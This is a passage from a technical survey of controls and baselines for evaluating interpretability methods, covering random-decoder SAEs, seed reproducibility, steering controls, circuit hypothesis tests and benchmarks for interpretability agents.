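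An SAE's encoder can learn to detect real features even when the decoder is random. Suppose the network represents legal language with a direction g. Some of the SAE's 73,728 random decoder directions will point slightly towards g by chance, the closest with a cosine similarity of about 0.09. Adding a little of such a direction whenever g is present makes the reconstruction slightly more accurate, and adding several of them helps more. Training therefore pushes the encoder to activate the corresponding latents on legal language. The label "legal language" would then be correct for such a latent, even though its decoder direction is random.

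Korznikov and colleagues suggest a related explanation, that the encoder mainly learns which of the random directions to combine, but they do not claim to have confirmed it. Under either explanation, a high label score is poor evidence that a decoder direction is meaningful. This matters when researchers use that direction, for example by adding it to the activations to change how a model behaves. The label may still correctly describe when the latent is active.

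The Frozen Encoder is the better control for labels, because training has no influence on what its latents respond to. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 in the BatchTopK version. For the fully trained SAE to average 0.90, at least two thirds of its latents must have scored above 0.7, since no score can exceed 1. By the same reasoning, the Frozen Encoder's average cannot have been higher than:

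0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.79

The claim that the baselines match the trained SAE therefore fails for the one baseline whose latents respond to random directions. The Soft-Frozen Decoder has an average of 0.88, close to the trained SAE's, but it uses a trained encoder.

Still, 30% of random directions scored above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues found that many of the baselines' best-scoring latents had abstract labels. The three examples they print, two from the Soft-Frozen Decoder and one from the Frozen Encoder, concern future events and deadlines, measurements and quantities, and people's kindness. A convincing label for a hand-picked latent is therefore weak evidence that training found that latent.

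The untrained SAE of Paulo and colleagues also had a random encoder, but three quarters of its labels scored 0.60 or less. The two studies used different networks, explainers and test passages, and Korznikov and colleagues allowed about three times as many latents to be active at once. Any of these differences could have changed the scores. A random direction's score seems to depend on the pipeline, so researchers need to run this baseline in their own instead of relying on a published figure.

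Sparse probing also depends only on the encoder, because the classifier takes latent activations as input. The Frozen Encoder scored between 0.64 and 0.72 in the table, much better than guessing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, since among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. A probing score should therefore be compared with that of an equally large random encoder rather than with the guessing score of 0.5.

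### How far a nearly frozen decoder can turn

The Soft-Frozen Decoder came closest to full training on most tests, so the argument depends heavily on how random this decoder is. Korznikov and colleagues introduced it to test what they call lazy training, the idea that an SAE gets its results through very small changes to its random starting values. They had noticed that after a tenth of its training, one of their JumpReLU SAEs explained 82% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, while its decoder directions still had cosine similarities of around 0.8 with their starting values.

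However, a cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a large change. Let s be a latent's starting direction and u any direction at right angles to it, both of length 1. Training can turn the decoder direction to:

d = 0.8s + 0.6u

The length of d is still 1, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Its cosine similarity with s is 0.8, which the constraint allows, and its cosine similarity with u is 0.6. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√2304, or 0.02. A latent that starts out unrelated to a feature can therefore end up with a cosine similarity to it nearly 30 times the typical value for random directions.

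Korznikov and colleagues argue that the baseline is almost certain to miss the network's features. The directions available to each latent form a cap on a sphere, centred on its starting direction. They calculate the probability that a given feature falls inside at least one of the 73,728 caps. If τ is the required cosine similarity, n the number of dimensions and m the number of latents, this probability is at most:

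m × exp(−nτ²/2) ≈ 5 × 10⁻³¹⁶

This calculation shows that no latent can point exactly at a feature, but a latent can be useful without doing so, and the baseline still leaves room for a great deal of learning. For any given feature, about half of the latents could reach a cosine similarity of 0.6, around 80 could reach 0.65, and it is very unlikely that any could reach 0.7.

Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits on layer 12 of Gemma. The next table adds the Frozen Decoder, whose directions start in the same way as the others but cannot turn. The second column follows from geometry, since a decoder direction with cosine similarity τ to its start can have a cosine similarity of at most √(1 − τ²) with a direction perpendicular to that start.

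| Required similarity to the start | Highest similarity to a direction at right angles | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fully trained) | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (Frozen Decoder) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Probing and causal editing scores changed little between limits of 0.80 and 0.95, and Korznikov and colleagues take this as evidence that such tests cannot establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The probing result is unsurprising because probing doesn't use the decoder. Causal editing does use it, and its score fell sharply when the decoder could not turn at all. Explained variance fell even more, from 0.691 to 0.430. The small rotation allowed by a limit of 0.95 therefore improves both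 scores substantially, so an SAE with that limit is far from equivalent to one with random directions.

The baseline does support the more limited conclusion that an SAE can do well on causal editing even if its decoder directions cannot closely match the network's features. A good causal editing score therefore does not show that the directions are accurate.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* has two published abstracts with different conclusions. The abstract in the ICML 2026 listing concludes that current metrics are not enough to certify that SAEs have learned meaningful features. The November 2026 abstract makes the stronger claim that current SAEs do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms, although that version's discussion section describes the work as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs. The comparisons with frozen baselines support only the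 narrower claim about metrics.

Korznikov and colleagues recommend testing new SAE designs by training all three baselines on the same data, using several seeds, and interpreting the gap on each metric separately instead of giving an overall pass or fail. For labels, the gap with the Frozen Encoder matters most.

### SAEs trained from different seeds

Another control, which needs no frozen parts, is to train two SAEs on the same network from different random starting values and compare their features. If an SAE finds the features the network uses, the two should find the same ones.

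Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. They matched the latents of the two SAEs one-to-one to maximize average cosine similarity, once for the encoder and once for the decoder. A latent counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

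On Pythia-160M, two SAEs with about 33,000 latents each shared only 42% of them. On Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 latents each shared 30%. Paulo and Belrose also compared nine SAEs on the Pythia model and found that about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight.

Latents that appeared in more SAEs had better labels on average, but many unshared latents also had good labels. One unshared latent was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.865. Its closest match in the other SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and a vague label about single characters, which scored 0.56. The first latent's label may be accurate, but whether the SAE had such a latent depended on the seed.

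Agreement also depended on the SAE's settings. It fell as Paulo and Belrose added latents or allowed more to be active at once, and rose with longer training. SAEs with a sparsity penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs. This may help explain why earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller SAEs with a penalty, found that more than 90% of latents were shared.

Even 42% is far more agreement than chance would produce, since two random dictionaries of this size would have practically no pairs above 0.7. This much agreement is also hard to reconcile with lazy training. If two latents started in unrelated directions and each turned only far enough to reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the same feature, their similarity to each other would be about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Latents with a similarity of 0.7 or more must usually have moved further than the Soft-Frozen Decoder allows. However, the Pythia SAEs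 had more time to move, because they were trained on 8 billion tokens, compared with 500 million for those of Korznikov and colleagues.

Agreement between SAEs can be close to chance when they are trained on too little data. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares every measure of agreement with its value for random dictionaries. For SAEs trained with limited computing power on stored activations, the similarity between decoders was within 1.5% of the random value, even though reconstruction seemed to have stopped improving. Reconstruction error alone would not have shown that the SAEs had found different directions.

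Agreement between seeds also separates trained networks from random ones more clearly than average label scores do, as in the GPT-2 experiment of Gerasimov and colleagues. But finding the same feature across seeds does not prove that the network uses it, because the SAEs could all have learned a pattern that comes from the text.

Disagreement between SAEs trained from different seeds is a problem for trying to make models safe by listing everything they represent. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's latents are better seen as one useful way of dividing up the activations than as a complete list. Even if every label in an SAE were correct, the lack of a latent for lying would be weak evidence that the model has no feature for lying, because an SAE trained from another seed might contain one.

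## Controls for claims about what a component causes

A label can predict exactly when a component is active and still be wrong about what the component does. For example, a latent in a Frozen Decoder SAE can have an accurate label even though its decoder direction is random. A neuron can also respond to a concept without any later layer using that response. Steering experiments in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) showed that labels written from activating passages often fail to describe a component's effect on the output.

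To find out what a component causes, researchers change its activation while the network runs and observe the output. In these interventions, they can set the activation to a chosen value, remove it (usually by setting it to zero) or swap in its value from another input. Steering adds a direction to the activations to push the output a certain way. These experiments need controls too, because changing almost anything in a network can change its output.

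### Testing the same labels by prediction and intervention

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested GPT-4's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL in both ways. For the observational test, they drew 300 neurons at random from those whose labels had scored at least 0.8 in simulation. A language model listed 20 words or phrases that fitted each label and wrote a sentence containing each one, and the team checked whether the neuron was active on those words or phrases. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron, and the language model judged whether that text fitted the label.

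Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50, so the labels covered about half of the text that activated their neurons. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". The average F1-score was 0.56, compared with 0.00 when the researchers paired labels with random neurons. The labels therefore contained information about their neurons but were much less accurate than their simulation scores suggested. Within this group, simulation scores and F1-scores had a correlation of −0.1.

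The interventional test used tasks that depend on the labelled concept. For example, given "The year after 2023 is", the network should answer 2024. The researcher records a neuron's activation on "The year after 2000 is" and inserts it while the network processes the first prompt. If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change to 2001. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that produce the expected answer.

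Huang and colleagues swapped groups of neurons because a single neuron rarely represents a whole concept. Their tasks covered numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which account for about 27% of the labels. For each concept, they ranked the neurons in a layer by the label scores and swapped the top 1%, then larger shares, up to the whole layer. They compared these groups with random groups of the same size, and with the neurons whose activations correlated most strongly with the concept in the test prompts.

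On most tasks, editing neurons chosen by their labels had about as much effect as editing random ones. Editing neurons chosen by labels about numbers had more effect than that, but far less than editing those chosen by the correlation method.

The correlation method serves as a positive control because it shows that swapping a limited group of neurons can change the answer. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the highest correlation accounted for 80% of the causal effect. This method had the advantage of choosing neurons using the test prompts, so the comparison with random neurons is fairer, and most of the labels failed it. However, the researchers found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the network's behaviour, so neurons may be the wrong components to label.

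### Scoring a label by its effect on the output

Paulo and colleagues developed intervention scoring for SAE latents. They add a latent's decoder direction while the network writes a continuation, and test whether the label describes how the text changed. The score is:

S = E[log p(z | i)] − E[log p(z | g)]

Here z is the label, i is text written with the intervention, g is text written without it, and E is the average over prompts. A language model, called the scorer, supplies p, the probability that the label fits the text. If the label "reputation" has a probability of 2% after the text written without the intervention and 8% after the text written with it, that prompt contributes log(0.08/0.02), or about 1.39.

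The experiment used 40 prompts for each latent, each cut off at the first token that activated the latent. The explainer received ten of these prompts, along with the tokens that the intervention made more likely, and wrote a label for the effect. The other 30 prompts were used for scoring, with continuations of up to eight tokens. Llama 3.1 8B was both explainer and scorer.

The score would be misleading if the interventions differed in strength. A large enough push in almost any direction can make a network produce the same few tokens whatever the prompt. If a random direction made it repeat "banana", the explainer could write "banana", the scorer would agree, and the direction would get an excellent score. Paulo and colleagues therefore fix the strength of the intervention, which they measure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the network's normal next-token probabilities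 p and the altered ones q:

D = Σ p(t) log(p(t)/q(t))

For example, if two tokens are equally likely and the intervention changes their probabilities to 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.51. A search adjusts the length of each added vector until the average divergence is within about 10% of a target. Giving every vector the same length would not equalize their effects on the output, because networks are more sensitive to some directions than others. A trained latent could then score higher than a random direction just because it changes the output more.

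The experiment had two negative controls. One repeated the labelling and scoring with the untrained SAE from the comparison of label scores. The other kept the trained latents but shuffled their labels. At layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, trained latents with their own labels scored higher than either control, and their lead over random latents grew with stronger interventions. Scores were higher in later layers, but the effects of random latents remained uninterpretable even there.

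These results support labels written from a latent's effects but do not validate labels written from activating passages. The two kinds of score had a slight negative correlation, so latents with poor fuzzing scores tended to have effects that were slightly easier to describe. *FADE* (2025), a framework that combines both kinds of measure, notes that earlier studies often found them correlated. In either case, one score cannot replace the other. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability* got the best results on both kinds of measure by combining a description of a component's inputs with one of its outputs.

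An intervention can also test an existing label. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, measured how often increasing a feature made the corresponding concept appear in the text. For example, increasing a latent labelled "references to Paris" should make the text mention Paris more. On four language models and 210 open-ended prompts, SAE latents did worse on simple concepts than the logit lens, which treats each vocabulary token as a feature. Bhalla and colleagues think wrong SAE labels are a likely reason. The logit lens also has a built-in advantage, because its features are defined by the tokens they promote.

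### Causal methods on random networks

Intervention tests can still produce false successes if the researcher searches for the best place to intervene. Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether a network implements a particular algorithm, by matching the algorithm's variables to parts of the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines a method that learns this match. The method trains an invertible function, called an alignment map, that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates and reserves some of them for a variable. The researcher swaps those coordinates between two inputs, converts the result back into activations and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Training adjusts the map so that the output matches the algorithm's prediction as often as possible.

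One task was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names recur in the same or reverse order. The team tested it on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest had learned the task.

With a sufficiently flexible nonlinear map, interchange intervention accuracy was 100% on randomly initialised models of every size. On a separate task of comparing pairs of vectors, accuracy was above 80% for a small random network. A researcher who looked only at these scores would conclude that the random networks implemented the algorithms.

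The alignment map itself probably performs the computation. A random network's activations usually retain enough information to identify the input. A flexible map can work out the order of the names from them, and can produce new activations that lead the remaining random layers to the right answer. Sutter and colleagues proved more generally that, for any algorithm and any network that solves the task, some map fits the algorithm perfectly to the network, provided that no two inputs have the same activations, any answer can be reached from every layer, and a few other conditions hold. The experiments went beyond this proof, since the random networks could not solve the task.

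The proof guarantees that such a map exists, but not that it will work on new data. The learned map had low accuracy when the training and test sentences contained different names. Linear maps followed the network's own improvement during training more closely than more flexible maps did, although they sometimes scored higher than the network. Testing on new data and limiting the map's flexibility both help, but neither replaces running the same search on a random network.

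The risk is much smaller for a label attached to one fixed latent, because there is no map to train. The risk increases again when researchers train a direction to fit a label, or try thousands of latents and report the one with the best effect. In those cases, the control should include the same amount of training or searching.

### Circuits compared with random circuits

Random interventions can also test claims about groups of components. A circuit is a subnetwork that researchers believe performs a particular task. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, devised three strict tests:

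- Equivalence: the circuit and the full network should outperform each other about equally often.
- Independence: once the circuit is disabled, the performance of the remaining network should be unrelated to that of the full network.
- Minimality: removing any connection should matter more than removing a connection that probably does nothing. To estimate the effect of useless connections, the researchers added random paths to the circuit and removed connections from those.

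They applied the tests to two artificial circuits, built into networks by hand, and four that earlier researchers had found in trained transformers.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both artificial circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated pattern) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (predicting a variable name in code documentation) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
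| Indirect object (the task with names above) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than (completing a range of years) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The artificial circuits are positive controls that show a correct circuit can pass. A pass means only that the test found no significant violation, so a test with too little data could pass a flawed circuit. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

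One study compared four circuits from trained transformers with random circuits, 100 at a time. The induction and docstring circuits reproduced the network's behaviour better than random circuits containing 30% of the network's connections. The other two did better than even random circuits containing 90%. The four circuits were far from arbitrary, although they failed most of the study's strict tests. The greater-than circuit could lose about half of its connections without becoming less faithful to the network.

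Disabling the circuits gave a less clear result. Disabling each of the four did more damage than disabling random circuits of the same size drawn from the rest of the network. When the random circuits could come from anywhere in the network, disabling the docstring circuit was no longer clearly more damaging.

The result also depended on how the researchers disabled a component. One method replaces its activations with those from a slightly altered prompt, such as one with a different year. With this method, disabling the whole network reduced performance on the greater-than and indirect object tasks less than disabling the circuit alone did. This did not happen when they set activations to zero. A large effect from disabling a component is therefore weak evidence by itself, and the random comparison should use the same replacement values.

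### Two pathways to the same output

A causal test can also miss a component that matters. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a network that has one input X, which is 0 or 1, and two internal components, A and B. Both components copy X, and the output Y is 1 if either of them is 1:

A = X, B = X, Y = A or B

Researchers usually test a circuit by setting every component outside it to 0 and checking whether the output stays the same. If the circuit contains only A, then B is 0 and the output is A, which equals X, so the circuit makes no errors. A circuit with only B, or with both A and B, also makes no errors. Only the empty circuit fails, on the share p of inputs where X is 1.

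Choosing the smallest circuit does not decide between A alone and B alone, because they are equally small and have identical roles in the network. Setting one component to 1 while X is 0 separates the three circuits. The full network then outputs 1, while a circuit that leaves out the changed component predicts 0.

| Circuit | Error on ordinary inputs | Prediction for X = 0, A set to 1 | Prediction for X = 0, B set to 1 |
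|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | p | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Full network | – | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both components matches the full network every time.

Removing a component to test its label can give a false negative. If components A and B both copy the input, removing A leaves the output unchanged because B still copies it, so A looks as useless as a random component. Setting A to 1 shows that it can control the output. The intervention to try is easy to see in this example, but in a large network the backup pathways may operate only in some contexts, and researchers do not know in advance where they are.

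*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) reports a possible case in a real model, Qwen3-1.7B. Three latents had labels about philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimers and wonder. Suppressing any one of them left the model's recipes and tyre-changing instructions intact. Suppressing all three together at the same setting preserved the grammar but replaced the content with placeholder text.

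Suppressing three latents disturbs the activations more than suppressing one, so the researchers compared it with random directions that distorted the activations by the same amount. A strict detector found placeholder text in 7 of 72 outputs with the three latents suppressed, but in only 6 of 2,400 outputs with 50 random directions. The size of the disturbance therefore cannot explain the damage. Doubts remain because all 72 outputs came from one set of latents, and because the researchers suppressed the latents by subtracting a fixed vector, which may push the activations beyond their normal range instead of just removing information.

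### Choosing random interventions

*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compared steering directions calculated from contrasting examples of a behaviour with three kinds of control. The steering directions shifted behaviour by 0.124 on average on the study's scale, while the controls stayed near zero. The first control used random directions of the same length, the second shuffled the labels of the examples before calculating the direction, and the third matched the steering direction's KL divergence on unrelated prompts. The third is the most demanding because it rules out the possibility that the steering direction merely disrupts the network more.

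*Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested steering in models that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, comparing each chosen direction with 20 random ones. The random directions often worked about as well. For one model, CheXOne, every chosen direction changed the F1-score by an amount within or near the random range. Steering that raises the score of every image can improve F1 at a fixed threshold because the model then misses fewer cases. Without the random control, researchers could have mistaken such a direction for one specific to pneumonia.

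Random directions can also affect a model's output. *Many Are My Names* (2026) studied latents that affect a model's persona and found that between 69% and 85% of random directions had no consistent effect, depending on the layer, compared with 21% to 26% of the latents. The researchers had filtered the latents beforehand, which may explain part of this gap. Some random directions changed the tone of the text, making it "melancholic" or "soft", for example, but none made the model adopt its assistant persona, as some latents did. A label about tone therefore needs stronger evidence than one about the assistant persona.

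Steering along a labelled direction can have a larger effect than steering along random directions even if the label is wrong. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) measured steering effects relative to five random directions of equal length. The average standardised effect was 4.94 with the original encoding of the answers and about zero when the researchers reversed the encoding. An effect that depended only on the meaning of the answers should have persisted after the reversal.

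Each type of random intervention rules out a different explanation. *SteerCheck* (2026) compares several ways of drawing random directions, and the table adds controls from the other studies.

| Control | What stays the same | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction of equal length | The size of the push | Any push of this size has the effect |
| Random direction with equal KL divergence | The change in the output | Any equal disruption has the effect |
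| Random direction within the main directions of variation | The part of activation space the network uses most | Any push in that part has the effect |
| Direction recalculated with random signs or shuffled examples | The data and the method of calculation | The method produces such directions from any grouping of the data |
| Another latent from the same SAE | The SAE and the size of the push | Any learned latent has the effect |
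| Another component's label | The intervention and the text it produced | The scorer accepts any label |

The random-sign control can be too strict. It applies to directions calculated by averaging the differences between paired examples, and it reverses each difference at random before averaging. If all the differences pointed the same way, every randomised direction would lie along the same line as the original, and about half would point in the original direction. *SteerCheck* therefore measures how closely the randomised directions align with the original.

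For a causal label on an SAE latent, the most useful controls are shuffled labels, random directions and other latents from the same SAE, with the directions and latents matched by KL divergence. Random directions alone are a weak control. A latent labelled "reputation" may have a clearer effect than a random direction, but the label is only specific if other latents do not also produce words about reputation. If the researcher calculated the direction from examples, the controls should also include a recalculated direction.

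Researchers should also test the intervention at several strengths. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen amplified the Qwen latent labelled "AI self-disclaimer". If the label described the latent's effect, the model should have described itself as an AI more often. At baseline, it did so in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. At a moderate strength, it instead began to write like a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of these answers were fully coherent. At the highest strength, the disclaimers disappeared. A test at one strength could therefore have confirmed or contradicted the label, depending on the strength chosen.

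## Tests with known answers

A low label score can mean that a component has no simple function, or that it has one and the pipeline failed to find it. Positive controls, which test the pipeline on components whose function is already known, can separate these cases. The known function can come from earlier research on a real network, or researchers can build it into an artificial one.

### Replicating published findings

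In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), Haklay, Prakash and colleagues built an agent that explains the components of circuits. They tested it on six circuits of 8 to 64 components each, which earlier researchers had analysed by hand. The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, received 20 example prompts and studied one component at a time. In each round it interpreted the latest results, listed three to five hypotheses and designed new experiments. It could check which tokens an attention head attended to, translate a component's output into likely next tokens, or replace a component's activation with its value from another prompt. It made about 14 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped components with similar descriptions.

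GPT-5 judged the agent's descriptions by matching each one to a published description for that circuit. A match counted as correct if the original researchers had put the component in the group with that published description.

For comparison, in a one-shot system, Claude wrote a description in a single pass from a fixed set of experimental results, much as in ordinary labelling pipelines. Both this system and the agent agreed fairly well with the published answers, and to about the same degree, although the agent ran extra experiments.

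Agreement with published answers needs a baseline, just as label scores do. In the largest circuit, which tracks which object is in which box, 40 of the 64 listed components belong to one group. A system that gave every component that group's description would be right 63% of the time.

The published answers can also be doubtful. Earlier researchers had described one attention head in Pythia-160M as a "previous-token" head, which copies information from the token just before. Haklay and colleagues ran it on 150 passages of general text, and the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. This doesn't refute the original label, which concerned one type of sentence, but it does mean that an agent that disagrees with such a label is not necessarily wrong.

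The box circuit had a similar problem. Its largest group of heads supposedly fetches the correct object. If so, those heads should attend to that object, and replacing their activations should make the correct answer less likely. Across 500 examples, some of the heads did not behave this way.

Comparing final answers also ignores how a system reached them. When the agent studied a GPT-2 head that copies the recipient's name, it tried prompts about companies instead of people and concluded that the head works only for human names. The published description does not include this limit, so the judge could not reward the finding. This may be why the agent scored no better than the one-shot system, or the extra experiments may not have made its answers more accurate. The comparison cannot show which explanation is right.

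### Recalled and guessed answers

A language model may have learned the published answer in training. Haklay and colleagues tested this by asking Claude about the well-known GPT-2 circuit for the indirect object task described earlier, without giving it any experimental results. In that task, if a sentence introduces Mary and John and ends with "John gave a drink to", the network should continue with "Mary". Claude correctly gave the layer and number of all three heads that copy the right name and all four that suppress the repeated one. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit, with some mistakes.

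Nobody would have noticed from the agent's work that Claude recognised the task, because Claude did not mention it, rarely used the published terminology and still got some components wrong.

Claude could also guess the answer. It said it did not recognise the box circuit, yet it often proposed a mechanism broadly like the published one. Researchers have documented only a few circuits in detail, with similar mechanisms, so a plausible guess has a good chance of being right. Verbalizers, language models that describe another model's activations in words, can similarly answer from their own knowledge.

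To test whether the systems used the evidence at all, Haklay and colleagues mixed the results of each experiment with a randomly shuffled copy:

(1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Setting α = 0 leaves the evidence intact, and α = 1 scrambles it entirely. Both systems became much less accurate once α exceeded 0.7, so memory alone cannot explain their performance. Below that level, accuracy hardly changed, either because the systems used memory to supply what was missing or because the real pattern was still detectable. For example, suppose the real result gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9 and the shuffling moves that probability to a random token. At α = 0.6, "Mary" still has a probability of about 0.36. The random token differs from prompt to prompt, but the correct name stays near the top every time.

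The score at α = 1 is the most useful baseline because it measures how well a system does from the prompts, its memory and guesswork alone. Only improvement over that score is evidence that the system can interpret experiments.

### Testing whether components are interchangeable

Haklay and colleagues also proposed a measure that needs no published answers. If two attention heads have the same function, swapping their weights should barely change the network's output. Each head has one set of weights that determines where it attends (KQ) and another that determines what it writes (OV). The researchers swapped each set separately and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is zero when the probabilities stay the same:

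distance = ½ × (√JSD for the KQ swap + √JSD for the OV swap)

They then calculated a silhouette score for each grouping of heads. Let a be a head's average distance to the other heads in its group, and b its average distance to the nearest other group. The head's score is:

(b − a) / max(a, b)

A head with a = 0.1 and b = 0.2 scores 0.5. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table gives averages over all heads and, for the two systems, over repeated runs as well.

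| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | One-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Names, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The random groups are the negative control, and the published groups are a rough positive control. Both systems scored better than the random groups on every circuit but usually scored well below the published groups. On the coloured-objects circuit, even the published groups scored close to zero, so that circuit is a weak test.

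This measure evaluates only the groups, so shuffling the descriptions between them could make every label wrong without changing the score. Two heads that have little effect on the output will also look interchangeable, even if they do different things.

### Circuits with built-in answers

A benchmark can avoid doubtful published answers by using networks that researchers built to carry out a known program. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, used 84 such small transformers, with 163 labelled components. A compiler turned a short program into each transformer, for example one that calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". Further training then made the weights more like those of an ordinary network while keeping each step of the program in a known component.

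The agent observes a component, proposes a hypothesis and tests it by intervening on the component, with up to three attempts. It then assigns one of five roles, describes what the component does and infers the task of the whole circuit. Two language models graded the descriptions, and the lower grade counted.

| Measure (0 to 1) | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
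| Correct role | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Quality of description | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct task | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Share of code that ran | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

The role scores are less impressive than they look. Of the 163 components, 43 are attention heads, which is also the combined number of components with the roles "aggregator" and "router". The other three roles cover the remaining 120, which are all MLPs (the parts of a layer that process each token separately). The type of component therefore seems to narrow down the role. If so, calling every attention head an aggregator and every MLP a "mapper" would be correct this often:

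(32 + 72) / 163 = 0.64

Qwen's 0.67 is barely better than this rule, which ignores what the components do. The quality of the descriptions separates the models more clearly.

All the models except Qwen nearly always based their hypotheses on what they had observed, but they had more trouble testing those hypotheses. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, although nearly half of its code failed to run. When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage, task accuracy fell by 1 to 14 percentage points and description quality by 0.01 to 0.07. Most of the score therefore came from the observations and the examples of the circuit's inputs and outputs.

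The examples given to an agent can reveal the task without any study of the network. On 31 of the circuits, the coding agent Claude Code identified the task as often as the purpose-built agent did, but it carried out a causal test in only 15 cases. In four cases it never loaded the network. A suitable negative control would give an agent the examples without the network, and its score would be the baseline that agents with the network have to exceed.

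### Artificial neurons and functions

OpenAI's original work on labelling neurons included a small positive control of 19 "neuron puzzles", which are artificial neurons with known explanations. A person also attempted the puzzles for comparison. With so few puzzles, one extra correct answer changes the success rate by about 5 percentage points, so the test can detect only large differences between explainers.

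*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) provides a much larger set of more than 2,000 functions. Some perform arithmetic or edit strings of letters. Others imitate neurons that respond to a concept, such as road transport, or that link one thing to another, such as a country to its capital. An explainer can choose inputs and observe the outputs, but it cannot see how a function works.

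For the concept functions, a second language model received the explainer's description and three words, and picked the word that the described function should respond to. Guessing is right a third of the time. As the explainer, GPT-4 succeeded in 56% of cases when it had to choose all its own inputs, and in 89% when it was given ten words with their outputs, two of them related to the concept. When it chose its own inputs, it tended to start with simple words like "apple", "dog" and "car", which give no information about a function that responds only to arachnids or *The New York Times*. Ordinary labelling pipelines avoid this problem by showing the explainer passages that activate the component.

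Explainers, including GPT-4, also often missed exceptions. Some functions returned "undefined" for a small part of their inputs, such as one that gave the capital of every country except those in South America. The score penalises missing an exception only lightly, because two of the ten test items come from the exceptional region and a description that ignores it can still match the other eight.

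The labels could be too broad as well. For the road transport function, GPT-4 tested "car", which returned 0.98, and "train", which returned only 0.13. Its label for the function was still "ground transportation vehicles", which includes trains.

The scoring method also affects the results. GPT-4's descriptions of string functions succeeded 82% of the time when the evaluator only had to pick the matching example from three. When Schwettmann and colleagues ran the code GPT-4 had written for the same functions and required exactly the right output, it succeeded 23% of the time. The wrong examples in the easier test came from other functions, so a vague description could be enough to rule them out, as with shuffled labels.

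Overall, the best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Today's models would probably do much better than GPT-4 did in 2023, but its kinds of error are still worth testing for, especially missed exceptions. A label for a safety-relevant component could be correct on nearly all text but omit the one context that matters for safety.

### Planted dictionaries

An accurate label is of limited use if the SAE has found the wrong directions. Researchers can test an SAE on artificial activations generated from features they have chosen, to see whether it finds those features. They cannot check this directly on a real network because nobody knows its true features.

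Korznikov and colleagues created 3,200 features as random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. Each activation vector was the sum of its active features, each multiplied by a random strength. They gave the SAEs exactly 3,200 latents and the correct level of sparsity, which nobody could do for a real network. They then compared each feature with the most similar decoder direction.

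| Setting | SAE design | Variance explained | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features equally common | TopK | – | 99.9% |
| | BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | about 67% | Almost none |
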